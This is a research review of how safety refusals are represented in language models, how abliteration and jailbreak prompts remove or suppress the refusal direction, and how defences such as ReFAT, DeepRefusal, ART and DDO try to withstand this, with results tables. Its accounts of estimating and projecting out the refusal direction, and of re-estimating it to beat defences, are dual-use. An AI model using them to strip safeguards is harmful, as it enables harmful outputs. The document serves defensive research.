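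The results for the general safety direction are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues write that removing it makes safety refusals collapse, while refusals unrelated to safety persist at roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Yet in the pooled test behind the table, removing the same direction from Gemma changed only 1.8 per cent of refusals.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions act alike. These networks are trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components, called latents, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Many latents respond to recognisable features of the text. The researchers identified the latents that were active more often when a model correctly refused than when it correctly complied. A few of these recurred across the categories, while many others were specific to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Adding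 the average direction of ten refusal latents raised both refusal and over-refusal, as the original directions had. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects.

On this evidence, the 11 directions are different mixtures of overlapping features. This is compatible with the independent directions Wollschläger and colleagues found, because an average over prompts blends every feature the prompts activate, whereas a search that penalises interaction can separate them. Both studies used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters in one and 14 billion in the other, and Joad and colleagues caution that larger models may have richer or more redundant circuits. The training data also affects the geometry, and some defences exploit this.

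### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the refusal direction stands for "harm", "danger" or something else. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer based on where in the prompt a model represents each concept.

A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the answer should begin. Most earlier work measured the refusal direction at the last of these template tokens. Zhao and colleagues also measured activations at the last token of the request, before the closing part of the template. They had noticed that models refused less often when that part was missing. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests, for instance, fell from 96 to 58.9 per cent.

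Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the researchers focused on harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template.

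Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 7B, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from refusal rates alone whether the two directions did different things.

The researchers therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. In Qwen2 7B, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests began to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". Subtracting the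 harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer that they were harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions. The refusal direction seems closer to a disposition to say no than to a representation of danger. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across types of risk than refusal directions, which were similar. The similarity of refusal directions fits Joad and colleagues' observation that safety refusals cluster together. The single-direction account works best for safety refusals and less well for the many other kinds of refusal.

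The separation matters for defence because the harmfulness signal may remain after a model stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of these prompts still clustered with those for harmful requests almost as strongly as before. A detector that reads this signal could therefore flag a request that the model no longer refuses. However, the refusal representation was similarly stable, so fine-tuning may leave both signals in place and change how later computation uses them. Projection instead deletes its target. An attacker could try to delete the harmfulness direction as well as the refusal direction, and subtracting the harmfulness direction was enough to change the model's answers about harm.

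### Models that reason before they answer

All of these experiments used models that start their answer right after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, intermediate text that can run to many sentences, and whether they refuse could be determined at any point in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied four open models. Three were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought.

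For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers sampled five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. In all four models, whether the model refused varied substantially less among answers that followed the same chain than among answers that followed different chains, so the prompt alone did not determine refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model would refuse.

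The researchers then took prompts on which the outcome depended heavily on the chain, cut the chains off after successive sentences, and had the models write the rest again. In a distilled version of Llama 8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. The same openings had similar effects in a second model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that distilled models copy the form of deliberation without its full function, but the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

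Removing a refusal direction still increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models. The removal worked less reliably than in models that don't reason, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original values. Refusal in reasoning models is evidently harder to separate from general ability with a single projection.

That is somewhat encouraging for defenders, because a model that reasons badly is less useful to an attacker. But the attack used the simple mean-difference method, and the results with optimised directions in ordinary models suggest that a better estimate of the direction could reduce the damage to reasoning. The models were also small by current standards, at 7 to 20 billion parameters.

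### What a defence would have to withstand

Each attack on refusal assumes something about the structure it has to remove, so the attacks reflect these disagreements. The table draws on Brugere and colleagues' survey of attacks published by others; they also built their own defence. They know of no weight-editing attack that estimates refusal nonlinearly, but they expect one to appear.

| What the attack assumes | What a defence would have to withstand |
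|---|---|
| Refusal depends on one mean direction | The loss of the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, whichever prompts, layer or token position the attacker uses to estimate it |
| Refusal has an affine offset | The same loss, with the component reset to its normal harmless value so that the model stays coherent |
| Refusal depends on several directions | The loss of several directions at once, including some that differ from the mean difference |
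| Harmful and harmless activations differ in their whole distributions | An edit that matches the spread and correlations of the two groups as well as their averages |
| No fixed structure; the attacker searches for an edit that works | An edit chosen for its results, with its location, strength and number of dimensions tuned together |

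## How did research on defences begin?

The earliest latent-space defences, from 2024, were meant to counter jailbreak prompts, hidden backdoors and harmful fine-tuning rather than abliteration. ReFAT, the first defence built around the refusal direction, appeared in September 2024, three months after Arditi and colleagues published their full paper. Two more defences against projection followed in 2025 and at least five in 2026.

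### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by exposing it to altered inputs during training. This is awkward with text because a token cannot change by a small amount, so some researchers instead make small changes to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In 2024, Casper and colleagues altered the residual stream, deeper in the network, and called the method latent adversarial training (LAT).

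LAT treats the model as two functions. The function f computes the activations up to a chosen layer, and g turns those activations into an answer. The objective is:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ are the weights, xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ is the desired answer. The loss L is high when the model gives yᵢ a low probability. The inner step searches for the perturbation δᵢ, with length at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model produces yᵢ despite the perturbation.

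According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), the original claim for LAT was that it would protect a model against failures its developers had not foreseen, including new attacks and trojans (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off), without needing examples of those failures.

Abliteration resembles one of those failures mathematically, because projecting out r is the same as adding the perturbation δ = −r(r·x), which has length |r·x|. In the earlier numerical example the component along r was 2, so an adversary with ε of at least 2 could have applied exactly this projection. However, LAT's adversary perturbs the model during training, while someone who abliterates the model estimates a new direction from the finished weights and removes it at every layer.

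Abbas and colleagues tested whether LAT helps in practice. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, a version with further adversarial training on its embeddings, and a version with LAT at the fourth layer. For each version they estimated a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, removed it, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

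They also looked at the shape of the refusal signal. They subtracted the activation for each harmless instruction from the activation for its harmful partner, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences. SVD finds perpendicular directions, or components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. The more the first component accounts for, the better a single vector summarises the differences. The figures below are percentages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

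| Version of Llama 2 7B | Variation in first component | Variation in second component | Refusals after removal of its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 (16.9–23.9) |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 (33.9–42.3) |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 16.9 (13.7–20.1) |

Two components accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the LAT model's refusal signal, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the noise in LAT to scatter it. After ablation, the LAT model refused less than the other two models. Its interval overlaps with the standard model's, so the experiment is weak evidence that LAT makes a model more vulnerable, but better evidence that LAT gives no protection against an attacker who uses the model's own refusal direction.

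The researchers also swapped directions between models. The LAT model's direction suppressed refusal in all three versions more effectively than the other two directions did. It lowered the refusals of the model with embedding training further, so the 38.1 per cent for that model partly reflects a poor estimate of the direction. The LAT model resisted slightly better than the other two when they used the same vector on all three, though Abbas and colleagues don't consider this conclusive. This would be of little practical help to a developer anyway, since anyone who downloads a LAT model can compute the direction from it.

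The study covered one model and one ablation method, but a separate experiment had similar results. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) ablated the refusal direction in versions of Llama 3 8B. The attack succeeded on 53.3 per cent of harmful requests without a defence, 45.0 per cent with LAT and 36.5 per cent with adversarial training on embeddings. LAT helped a little here, but embedding training again did better.

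### Circuit breakers and other changes to the representation

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, in 2024. Their method penalises the model during training if its activations just before harmful output stay close to those of the original model. The later layers then no longer receive the input from which they produced the harmful text. Zou and colleagues originally claimed that even if an adversarial prompt got past the model's refusal, the model would be unable to continue the harmful answer.

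RepBend belongs to the same family. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) group it with methods that reshape the geometry of a model's activations during training, and they compare their own defence with it and other trained defences.

Researchers disagree about whether circuit breakers resist abliteration. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) scored refusal before and after ablation, with higher scores meaning more refusal. On Llama 3 8B, the score fell about as much with circuit breakers (from 9.92 to 5.54) as without a defence (from 10.03 to 5.69). On Gemma 2 9B, it ended at about −16.0 in both cases. Muhamed and colleagues, by contrast, list circuit breakers among the trained defences that preserve refusal under the standard attack.

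The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Circuit breakers can prevent a harmful answer without producing a refusal, and a refusal score would not count that as a success. The results also depend on the model. When Brugere and colleagues scored harm instead of refusal, harm under mean-difference ablation on Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 0.80 with circuit breakers, but on Llama 3.2 1B circuit breakers cut harm under the strongest abliteration attack from 0.83 to 0.29. Any protection circuit breakers give against abliteration is incidental, and a developer could not rely on it without testing the particular model.

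### Training against tampering

TAR (tampering attack resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues, was a response to harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write its main objective as an average over simulated attacks. In slightly simplified notation:

L_TAR(θ) = E over a in A of [ L_TR(a(θ)) ]

A is a collection of fine-tuning attacks, and a(θ) is the model's weights after one of them. L_TR is high when the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. At each training step, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures L_TR on the result, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. This is meant to produce weights from which fine-tuning can't easily recover harmful behavior.

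Another term protects ordinary abilities:

L_ret(θ) = CE(θ) + ‖h_θ − h_θ₀‖²

In L_ret, CE is the usual next-token loss on harmless answers, and the other term is the squared distance between the activations of the trained model and the original model (weights θ₀) on harmless text. TAR minimises L_TAR + λL_ret, where λ sets the balance between resistance and usefulness.

SEAM, by Wang and colleagues, trains a model so that an attacker who fine-tunes it to be harmful also makes it worse at everything else. It does this by making the gradient that would improve harmful answers point against the gradient that would improve harmless ones.

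Both methods are based on the assumption that an attacker has to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues questioned this because a pre-trained model already contains much harmful knowledge. Much harmful fine-tuning therefore adds no new knowledge and only removes the model's refusals, which abliteration does without training.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 0 to 96 per cent on the model with SEAM and from 4 to 62 per cent on the model with TAR. Without either safeguard, the rate reached 97 per cent.

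These figures favour the attacker because they count a request as a success if any one of 96 edited versions of the model complied. With a single version, chosen in advance using other prompts, the attack succeeded on 84 per cent of requests against SEAM and 30 per cent against TAR. Kuo and colleagues also report two different HarmBench results for TAR, 33 per cent in one table and 77 per cent in another, for what they describe as the same full search. TAR evidently gave some protection against an attack it was not designed for, but the experiment does not establish how much.

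### Defences aimed at the projection

The first defence to use the refusal direction came from research on prompt attacks. Yu and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, Meta and University College London, studied four kinds on three models. Some append nonsense strings to the request, and others wrap it in a story or have another model rewrite it. All four moved the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations' component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

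Arditi and colleagues had seen the same effect with one string on one model. The broader result suggested a faster way to do adversarial training. Earlier methods were slow because they searched for a new attack prompt or perturbation at every step. Yu and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction and trained the model to refuse without it. They called this refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. By their count, it needs 1.5 forward passes through the model, compared with 2,566 for R2D2, which searches for attack prompts.

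ReFAT was therefore mainly a way to defend against jailbreak prompts with less compute, and ablation was one of the five attacks it was tested on. It reduced ablation's success rate on Llama 3 8B to 10.4 per cent, far below the rates for LAT and embedding training.

Research in 2025 addressed abliteration more directly. Abu Shairah and colleagues named it in the title of their paper on Extended-Refusal, which trains models to spread their refusals over many tokens. Xie and colleagues developed DeepRefusal, which removes refusal directions at random during fine-tuning so that the model has to rebuild its refusals without them. They tested it against prompt attacks as well as ablation, much as Yu and colleagues had done.

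In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues introduced ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) in response to their own results on TAR and SEAM. ART adds a simulated abliteration to the training objective, and developers can apply it on top of a defence against fine-tuning.

### From hardening refusal to corrupting the estimate

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART all prepare a model for an attacker removing an estimated direction. From August 2026, several groups developed defences that interfere with the attacker's estimate instead.

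Truong argued that abliteration works so well because the refusal direction is easy to extract, and that earlier defences had overlooked this. In *Bait-and-Recover*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2026) described the attack as depending on two conditions. The attacker must be able to observe an internal signal that correlates with refusal, and editing the model against that signal must change its behaviour predictably. A defender who breaks the connection between the signal and the effect of editing against it can leave the model's refusals as they are and let the attacker measure something misleading.

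One motive for the change was to reduce computation. Muhamed and colleagues object that a developer has to repeat safety training for every new version of a model. Their edit, DDO, takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and leaves most of the weights unchanged. They estimate that it takes 30 to 450 times less compute than the trained defences, though this figure covers only one configuration, and finding a good one requires trying many.

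The other motive was a suspicion that hardened refusal is brittle. Brugere and colleagues point out that when a model is trained to withstand the loss of one estimated direction, its safety depends on that estimate. An attacker can compute another direction from different prompts, at a different layer or from a different token, and the new estimate will work because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are still far enough apart.

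This criticism is fair, but a version of it also applies to the newer defences. A defence that corrupts one method's estimate of the direction may not corrupt another's. Gao and colleagues tested only the difference in means and left other estimators as an open question. Muhamed and colleagues did test an attacker who re-estimates the direction after each removal, and this attack succeeded far more often than the standard one. Corrupting the estimate changes the obstacle an attacker faces and may take fewer resources, but the attacker can still try to re-estimate the direction.

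Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote the papers on both ART, which hardens refusal, and DDO, which followed only four months later and corrupts the attacker's estimate. INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues, also targets the estimate, but it shrinks the difference that the attacker measures instead of adding a false signal. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) does not try to preserve refusal. It trains the model so that many of its harmful answers contain serious errors once refusal is removed.

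| Date | Defence | Authors and institutions | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | ReFAT | Yu and colleagues, University of Toronto, Meta and University College London | Train the model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing |
| May 2025 | Extended-Refusal | Abu Shairah, Hammoud, Ghanem and Turkiyyah | Spread each refusal over many tokens |
| 2025 | DeepRefusal | Xie, Zhang, Liu, Ma and Liu | Remove refusal directions at random in training, so that refusal has to rebuild |
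| May 2026 | ART | Kuo and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University and the Simons Institute at Berkeley | Add simulated abliteration to the training objective |
| August 2026 | AMRA | Truong, independent | Replace the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjust later layers to read them |
| September 2026 | DDO | Muhamed and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University | Add a strong decoy signal for the attacker to remove |
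| September 2026 | Bait-and-Recover | Gao and colleagues | Distort the activations where the attacker measures them and repair them one layer later |
| 2026 | INSEP | Brugere and colleagues, J.P. Morgan | Make harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction |

### Is it a research discipline yet?

Research on these defences has a well-defined problem and a growing literature, but it is not yet a discipline because it lacks shared tests and independent replication. Groups have sometimes worked without building on one another's research. In August 2026, Truong described AMRA as, to his knowledge, the first edit to a finished model's weights that, without fine-tuning, targets how easily the refusal direction can be extracted. A month later, Muhamed and colleagues described DDO as, to their knowledge, the first defence against refusal ablation to work on a finished model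 without fine-tuning it. At least one of these claims needs qualifying, and the most likely explanation is that the two projects overlapped.

The threat models all assume that the attacker has the released weights and wants a usable model without refusals. The defences from Truong, Muhamed and colleagues, and Russinovich also require that the attacker has no copy of the original, undefended model, since anyone with that copy can abliterate it and ignore the defended one. These methods can therefore protect only models that nobody has released yet. The experiments use models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, whose originals are already public, as stand-ins for a first release.

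Beyond the basics, researchers assume quite different attackers, so a defence described as "robust" in two papers may be robust against different attacks. Truong repeats the standard attack on the defended model. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who runs Heretic, an automated abliteration tool, with its default way of estimating the direction. Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker with limited resources who knows that the developer used DDO and adapts to it, but does not fine-tune. Brugere and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited computing time, but they did not test one who optimises a new direction against the defended model.

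The benchmarks also vary. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that each defence against abliteration had been tested against at most one abliteration attack, compared with at most four other defences and evaluated on at most five base models. Extended-Refusal was not compared with any other defence. Attack researchers, in turn, have mostly demonstrated their methods on undefended models. The survey's finding of at most one attack per defence no longer holds for DDO, which Muhamed and colleagues tested against standard ablation, repeated ablation and Heretic.

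Even results on similar models are hard to compare, because the papers report different quantities. Truong gives AMRA a refusal score of 7.85 on Llama 3 8B after ablation. Gao and colleagues report that their four defended models still refused an average of 71.75 per cent of harmful requests after the most damaging edit that left ordinary behaviour nearly intact. Muhamed and colleagues report that standard ablation succeeded on 1.8 per cent of requests when DDO was used to defend Llama 3 8B. Heretic may become a common basis for comparison, since Muhamed, Gao and Brugere and their colleagues all use it, but each group scores the outcome differently.

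Few of the papers have been peer-reviewed at a conference. ReFAT appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and DeepRefusal in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Brugere and colleagues list no conference for the other defences they cite. Most of those are only months old, so the lack of a listed conference reflects their age more than their quality. The older general defences have a stronger record of peer review, with circuit breakers appearing at NeurIPS 2024 and TAR at ICLR 2025.

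Replication has only just started. Brugere and colleagues retrained six published defences, three of them designed to resist abliteration, on eight base models with three random seeds each. Some performed poorly, including ReFAT, which scored below the undefended model on five of the eight on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. These findings seriously challenge the original results, but Brugere and colleagues used each method's published default settings, which may not suit every model. When they searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, most of the methods they tuned improved, by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

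They were also comparing their own defence with rivals, as Yu, Truong and Muhamed had done. Researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own method and have less reason to do the same for others, though this doesn't make the comparisons wrong. Abbas and colleagues had no competing defence to promote, but studied only LAT and embedding training, on a single model.

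## Can a model be trained to refuse after the direction is removed?

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART all delete the refusal direction during training and adjust the weights until the model behaves more safely without it. In their published tests, this cut the success rate of projection attacks by anywhere from a fifth to nearly 100%, depending on the method and model.

### Training with the direction missing

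Ordinary refusal training makes refusals of harmful requests more likely, but nothing in it determines where in the network the refusal comes from. If one direction is enough, the model can rely on that direction alone. Training against ablation takes the direction away, so the model has to find another way to refuse. ReFAT is the simplest version, and Yu and colleagues run it as a loop:

1. Run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and compute the difference in means at each layer.
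2. Give the model a harmful request and, while it processes the request, remove the component along that direction from its activations.
3. Adjust the weights so that a refusal becomes more likely despite the removal.
4. Give the model a harmless request, leave its activations alone, and adjust the weights so that a helpful answer becomes more likely.
5. Repeat, computing a new direction every four steps, because the old one goes out of date as the weights change.

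In slightly simplified notation, the loss is:

L(θ) = −q E[log p_θ(y | x, r removed)] − (1 − q) E[log p_θ(y | x)] − E[log p_θ(y′ | x′)]

Here x is a harmful request and y a refusal, while x′ is a harmless request and y′ a helpful answer. Training removes the direction for a share q of the harmful examples. Yu and colleagues set q to 0.5, so the model also learns to refuse with the direction intact. Without the last term, the model could minimise the loss by refusing everything. The direction is removed only during training, so the finished model runs without extra code.

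A small example shows why a developer needs to update the direction during training. Suppose harmless requests produce activations near (0, 0) and harmful ones near (4, 0), so refusal depends on the direction r = (1, 0). If the developer removes only r throughout training, the model might end up producing (4, 3) for harmful requests. Removing r then leaves (0, 3), and the second component can still trigger a refusal. But an attacker who measures the new model will find the direction (0.8, 0.6), and projecting that out of (4, 3) removes both components, leaving (0, 0).

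If the developer keeps re-estimating the direction, the model has to refuse with the current difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests removed. The theorem behind LEACE implies that a linear readout at that layer can then do no better than a constant guess at telling the two kinds of request apart. Refusal has to depend on other information, such as nonlinear traces of the request or differences that a sample of 64 requests missed.

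### Do jailbreak prompts suppress the same direction?

Yu and colleagues chose this training because the jailbreak prompts they studied all seemed to suppress the refusal direction. They compared successful jailbreaks of 400 harmful requests with the original requests, layer by layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, the jailbreaks moved the average activation against the refusal direction at every layer except the earliest.

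The alignment was well above chance, but chance alignment is close to zero. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3 8B's residual stream, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. A jailbreak could exceed this and still have most of its effect through other directions.

The causal test is stronger, because the jailbreaks mostly failed when Yu and colleagues held the component along the refusal direction at its usual value for harmful requests. Adding the refusal direction can make models refuse harmless requests too, but holding the component at this value only lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, from 7.24 to 7.07 out of 10. The score would have fallen much further if the model had started refusing ordinary questions.

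*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) also found that six prompt attacks reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction by up to 83 per cent. Together, the results show that many successful jailbreaks suppress the direction and that most of them would fail if they didn't. But a model that can refuse without the direction may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, because an attacker can search for a prompt that suppresses whatever the model uses instead.

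Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the direction approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could choose. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that the refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. This is weak evidence, because most random vectors have little to do with refusal. An optimised perturbation would have been a better comparison.

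### ReFAT on three models

The table gives attack success rates as percentages, averaged over three judge models. The third column is a control, in which Yu and colleagues trained on the same examples without removing the direction.

| Model | Undefended, after ablation | Refusal training only, after ablation | ReFAT, after ablation | ReFAT, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
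| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 | 5.2 |

On Llama 3, nearly all of the improvement came from removing the direction during training. On Gemma, the extra refusal examples alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The attack still adds about 3 percentage points of harm on Llama 3 and about 15 on Mistral, as the last column shows.

ReFAT also helped against adversarial prompts. The success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of apparent nonsense to append to the request, fell from 27.1 to 13.3 per cent on Llama 3 and from 61.4 to 11.6 per cent on Gemma. MMLU scores changed by less than one point. Compliance with harmless requests that look risky fell by 4 points on Mistral and hardly changed on the other two models.

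When Yu and colleagues ablated the undefended Llama 3 and asked it how to steal someone's identity, it answered cheerfully and began listing steps. The ReFAT version, also ablated, began in the same chatty tone but declined a sentence later. This suggests that ablation still affected how the answer began but no longer prevented the refusal.

### Removing the direction at random

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduce DeepRefusal, which puts more emphasis on this kind of recovery. They argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that gets past those tokens without refusing tends to keep answering. This is why attackers can succeed by prefilling, which means writing the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

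DeepRefusal therefore removes the direction at random places. For an activation h at layer l and token t, the edit is:

h′ = h − Q_l M_{l,t} r(r·h)

Q_l is drawn separately for each layer and equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. M_{l,t} is drawn the same way for each token within a layer. The direction is removed only where both equal 1, which at p = 0.5 is a quarter of the layer-token pairs on average. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to switch to a refusal.

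Randomness should help because a model trained with the direction always removed everywhere could learn a way of refusing that works only in that state. With random removal, the direction may be missing at one layer and present at the next, or disappear halfway through an answer. The model can't rely on it at any particular point, so it has to learn to restore refusal at many layers and tokens. Dropout, an older technique that switches off random units during training, relies on similar reasoning.

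Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama 3 8B. The figures are percentages, and the over-refusal test used harmless requests that look risky.

| p | Success rate of ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Removing the direction everywhere protected the model from ablation at least as well as removing it at random, but random removal led to less over-refusal, 28.5 per cent compared with 49.5. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that random removal makes refusal more robust, though it does support p = 0.5 as a compromise between protection and over-refusal. The protection also appears abruptly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, so a developer who set p slightly too low on another model might get almost no protection.

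With p at 0.5, Xie and colleagues attacked each defended model with a direction estimated from that model and, separately, with one estimated from the original. The defended model's direction gave success rates of 0.2 per cent on Llama 3 8B and 0.0 per cent on Gemma 7B, down from 92.5 and 78.9. (The 3.3 per cent in the table is for the same setting on Llama 3, which gives some idea of the variation between experiments.) On Llama 2 7B, the original model's direction failed completely, but the defended model's direction succeeded on 36.9 per cent of requests.

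The Llama 2 result is what we would expect from the (4, 3) example, because DeepRefusal removes one fixed direction, calculated before training. In the other two models, training evidently rebuilt refusal in a way that a new estimate of the direction did not capture. Xie and colleagues do not report a result for removing the own direction of their fourth model, Mistral 7B.

They did try recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. The new estimates were unstable, and the attack succeeded on 75.8 per cent of requests. This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' results on the same base model, but the comparison is flawed because something other than the choice of direction may have gone wrong. Prefilling attacks also succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time against the recomputed version, although refusal training with harmful prefixes and no ablation had reduced that rate to 3.0 per cent.

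Xie and colleagues also trained a variant of DeepRefusal without the harmful prefixes. Ablation still never succeeded against it, but GCG succeeded on 50 per cent of requests, compared with 62 per cent after plain refusal training on the same data and 24 per cent for the original model. If GCG worked only by suppressing the original direction, this variant should have resisted it, because it refuses without that direction. Including the prefixes lowered GCG's success rate to 2 per cent, so much of DeepRefusal's strength against prompts comes from teaching the model to switch to refusing after it has begun a harmful response.

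DeepRefusal barely affected MMLU scores, but it lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.4 to 1.0 points on all four models. Plain refusal training caused similar drops, so the ablation is probably not the main cause.

### Why defences against fine-tuning don't stop a projection

The test of SEAM and TAR led to ART. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities, but only if the attacker follows a gradient. It trains the model so that the gradient of its loss on harmful answers, g_h, and the gradient of its loss on harmless answers, g_b, point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step on harmful answers moves the weights by −ηg_h, where η is the step size, and this changes the loss on harmless answers by about −η(g_b·g_h). Because the gradients oppose each other, g_b·g_h is negative and the loss on harmless answers rises.

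A projection does not follow g_h, so it does not necessarily cause this damage. Kuo and colleagues measured the effect of projection on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rates below are for BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests. As before, an attack counts as successful if any edited version of the model complied with the request.

| Safeguard | No attack | After projection | MMLU before the attack |
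|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85 | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 47.4 |

The projection left the SEAM model's general abilities almost intact, with an MMLU score of 61.5. TAR looks much stronger, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points before any attack. A model that has lost that much ability may also be worse at giving harmful answers, so the 26 per cent result can't be attributed entirely to resistance. In a second experiment on the same model and benchmark, with a different judge, projection succeeded against TAR on 83 per cent of requests.

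Results on smaller models were mixed. TAR reduced the attack's success rate only from 93 to 76 per cent on Gemma 3 1B, while SEAM reduced it from 70 to 16 per cent on a small Qwen model. A defence against fine-tuning can evidently help against projection on some models, but a developer would have no reason to expect it to.

### Training against the worst layer

ART simulates the attack on the weights rather than the activations. It computes a direction at every layer and tries projecting each one out separately. It then keeps the edit that makes harmful text easiest for the model to produce, and trains against that edit. Every ten steps in the Gemma experiment, it searches for the worst layer again. The loss is:

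L(θ) = −γ₁ log(CE_edited(harmful text) + ε) + γ₂ CE(harmless text)

CE is the next-token loss, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. CE_edited is the same loss for the model after the simulated attack, ε is a small constant, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Minimising the first term makes harmful text less likely in the edited model. The logarithm weakens this effect as CE_edited rises. Ignoring ε, the term's gradient is the gradient of CE_edited divided by −CE_edited, so the gradient of CE_edited is scaled down eight times more at a loss of 4 than at a loss of 0.5. This limits the damage training can do to the rest of the model.

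ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse after the direction is removed, whereas ART only makes harmful text unlikely. Kuo and colleagues left refusal training out of ART because they found that it made the model refuse more harmless requests. A low attack success rate under ART may therefore mean that the edited model is producing poor or irrelevant text rather than refusing.

The table gives the success rate of projection on BeaverTails, in per cent.

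| Model | Other safeguard | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 93 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SEAM | 80 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | TAR | 76 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 99 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEAM | 98 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAR | 83 | 67 |

ART helped in every case, but the attack still succeeded on about half of requests or more. These rates are not comparable with ReFAT's much lower 10.4 per cent. The Gemma tests, at least, again allowed the attacker many attempts per request, and Kuo and colleagues deliberately kept the training short and present ART as a first attempt.

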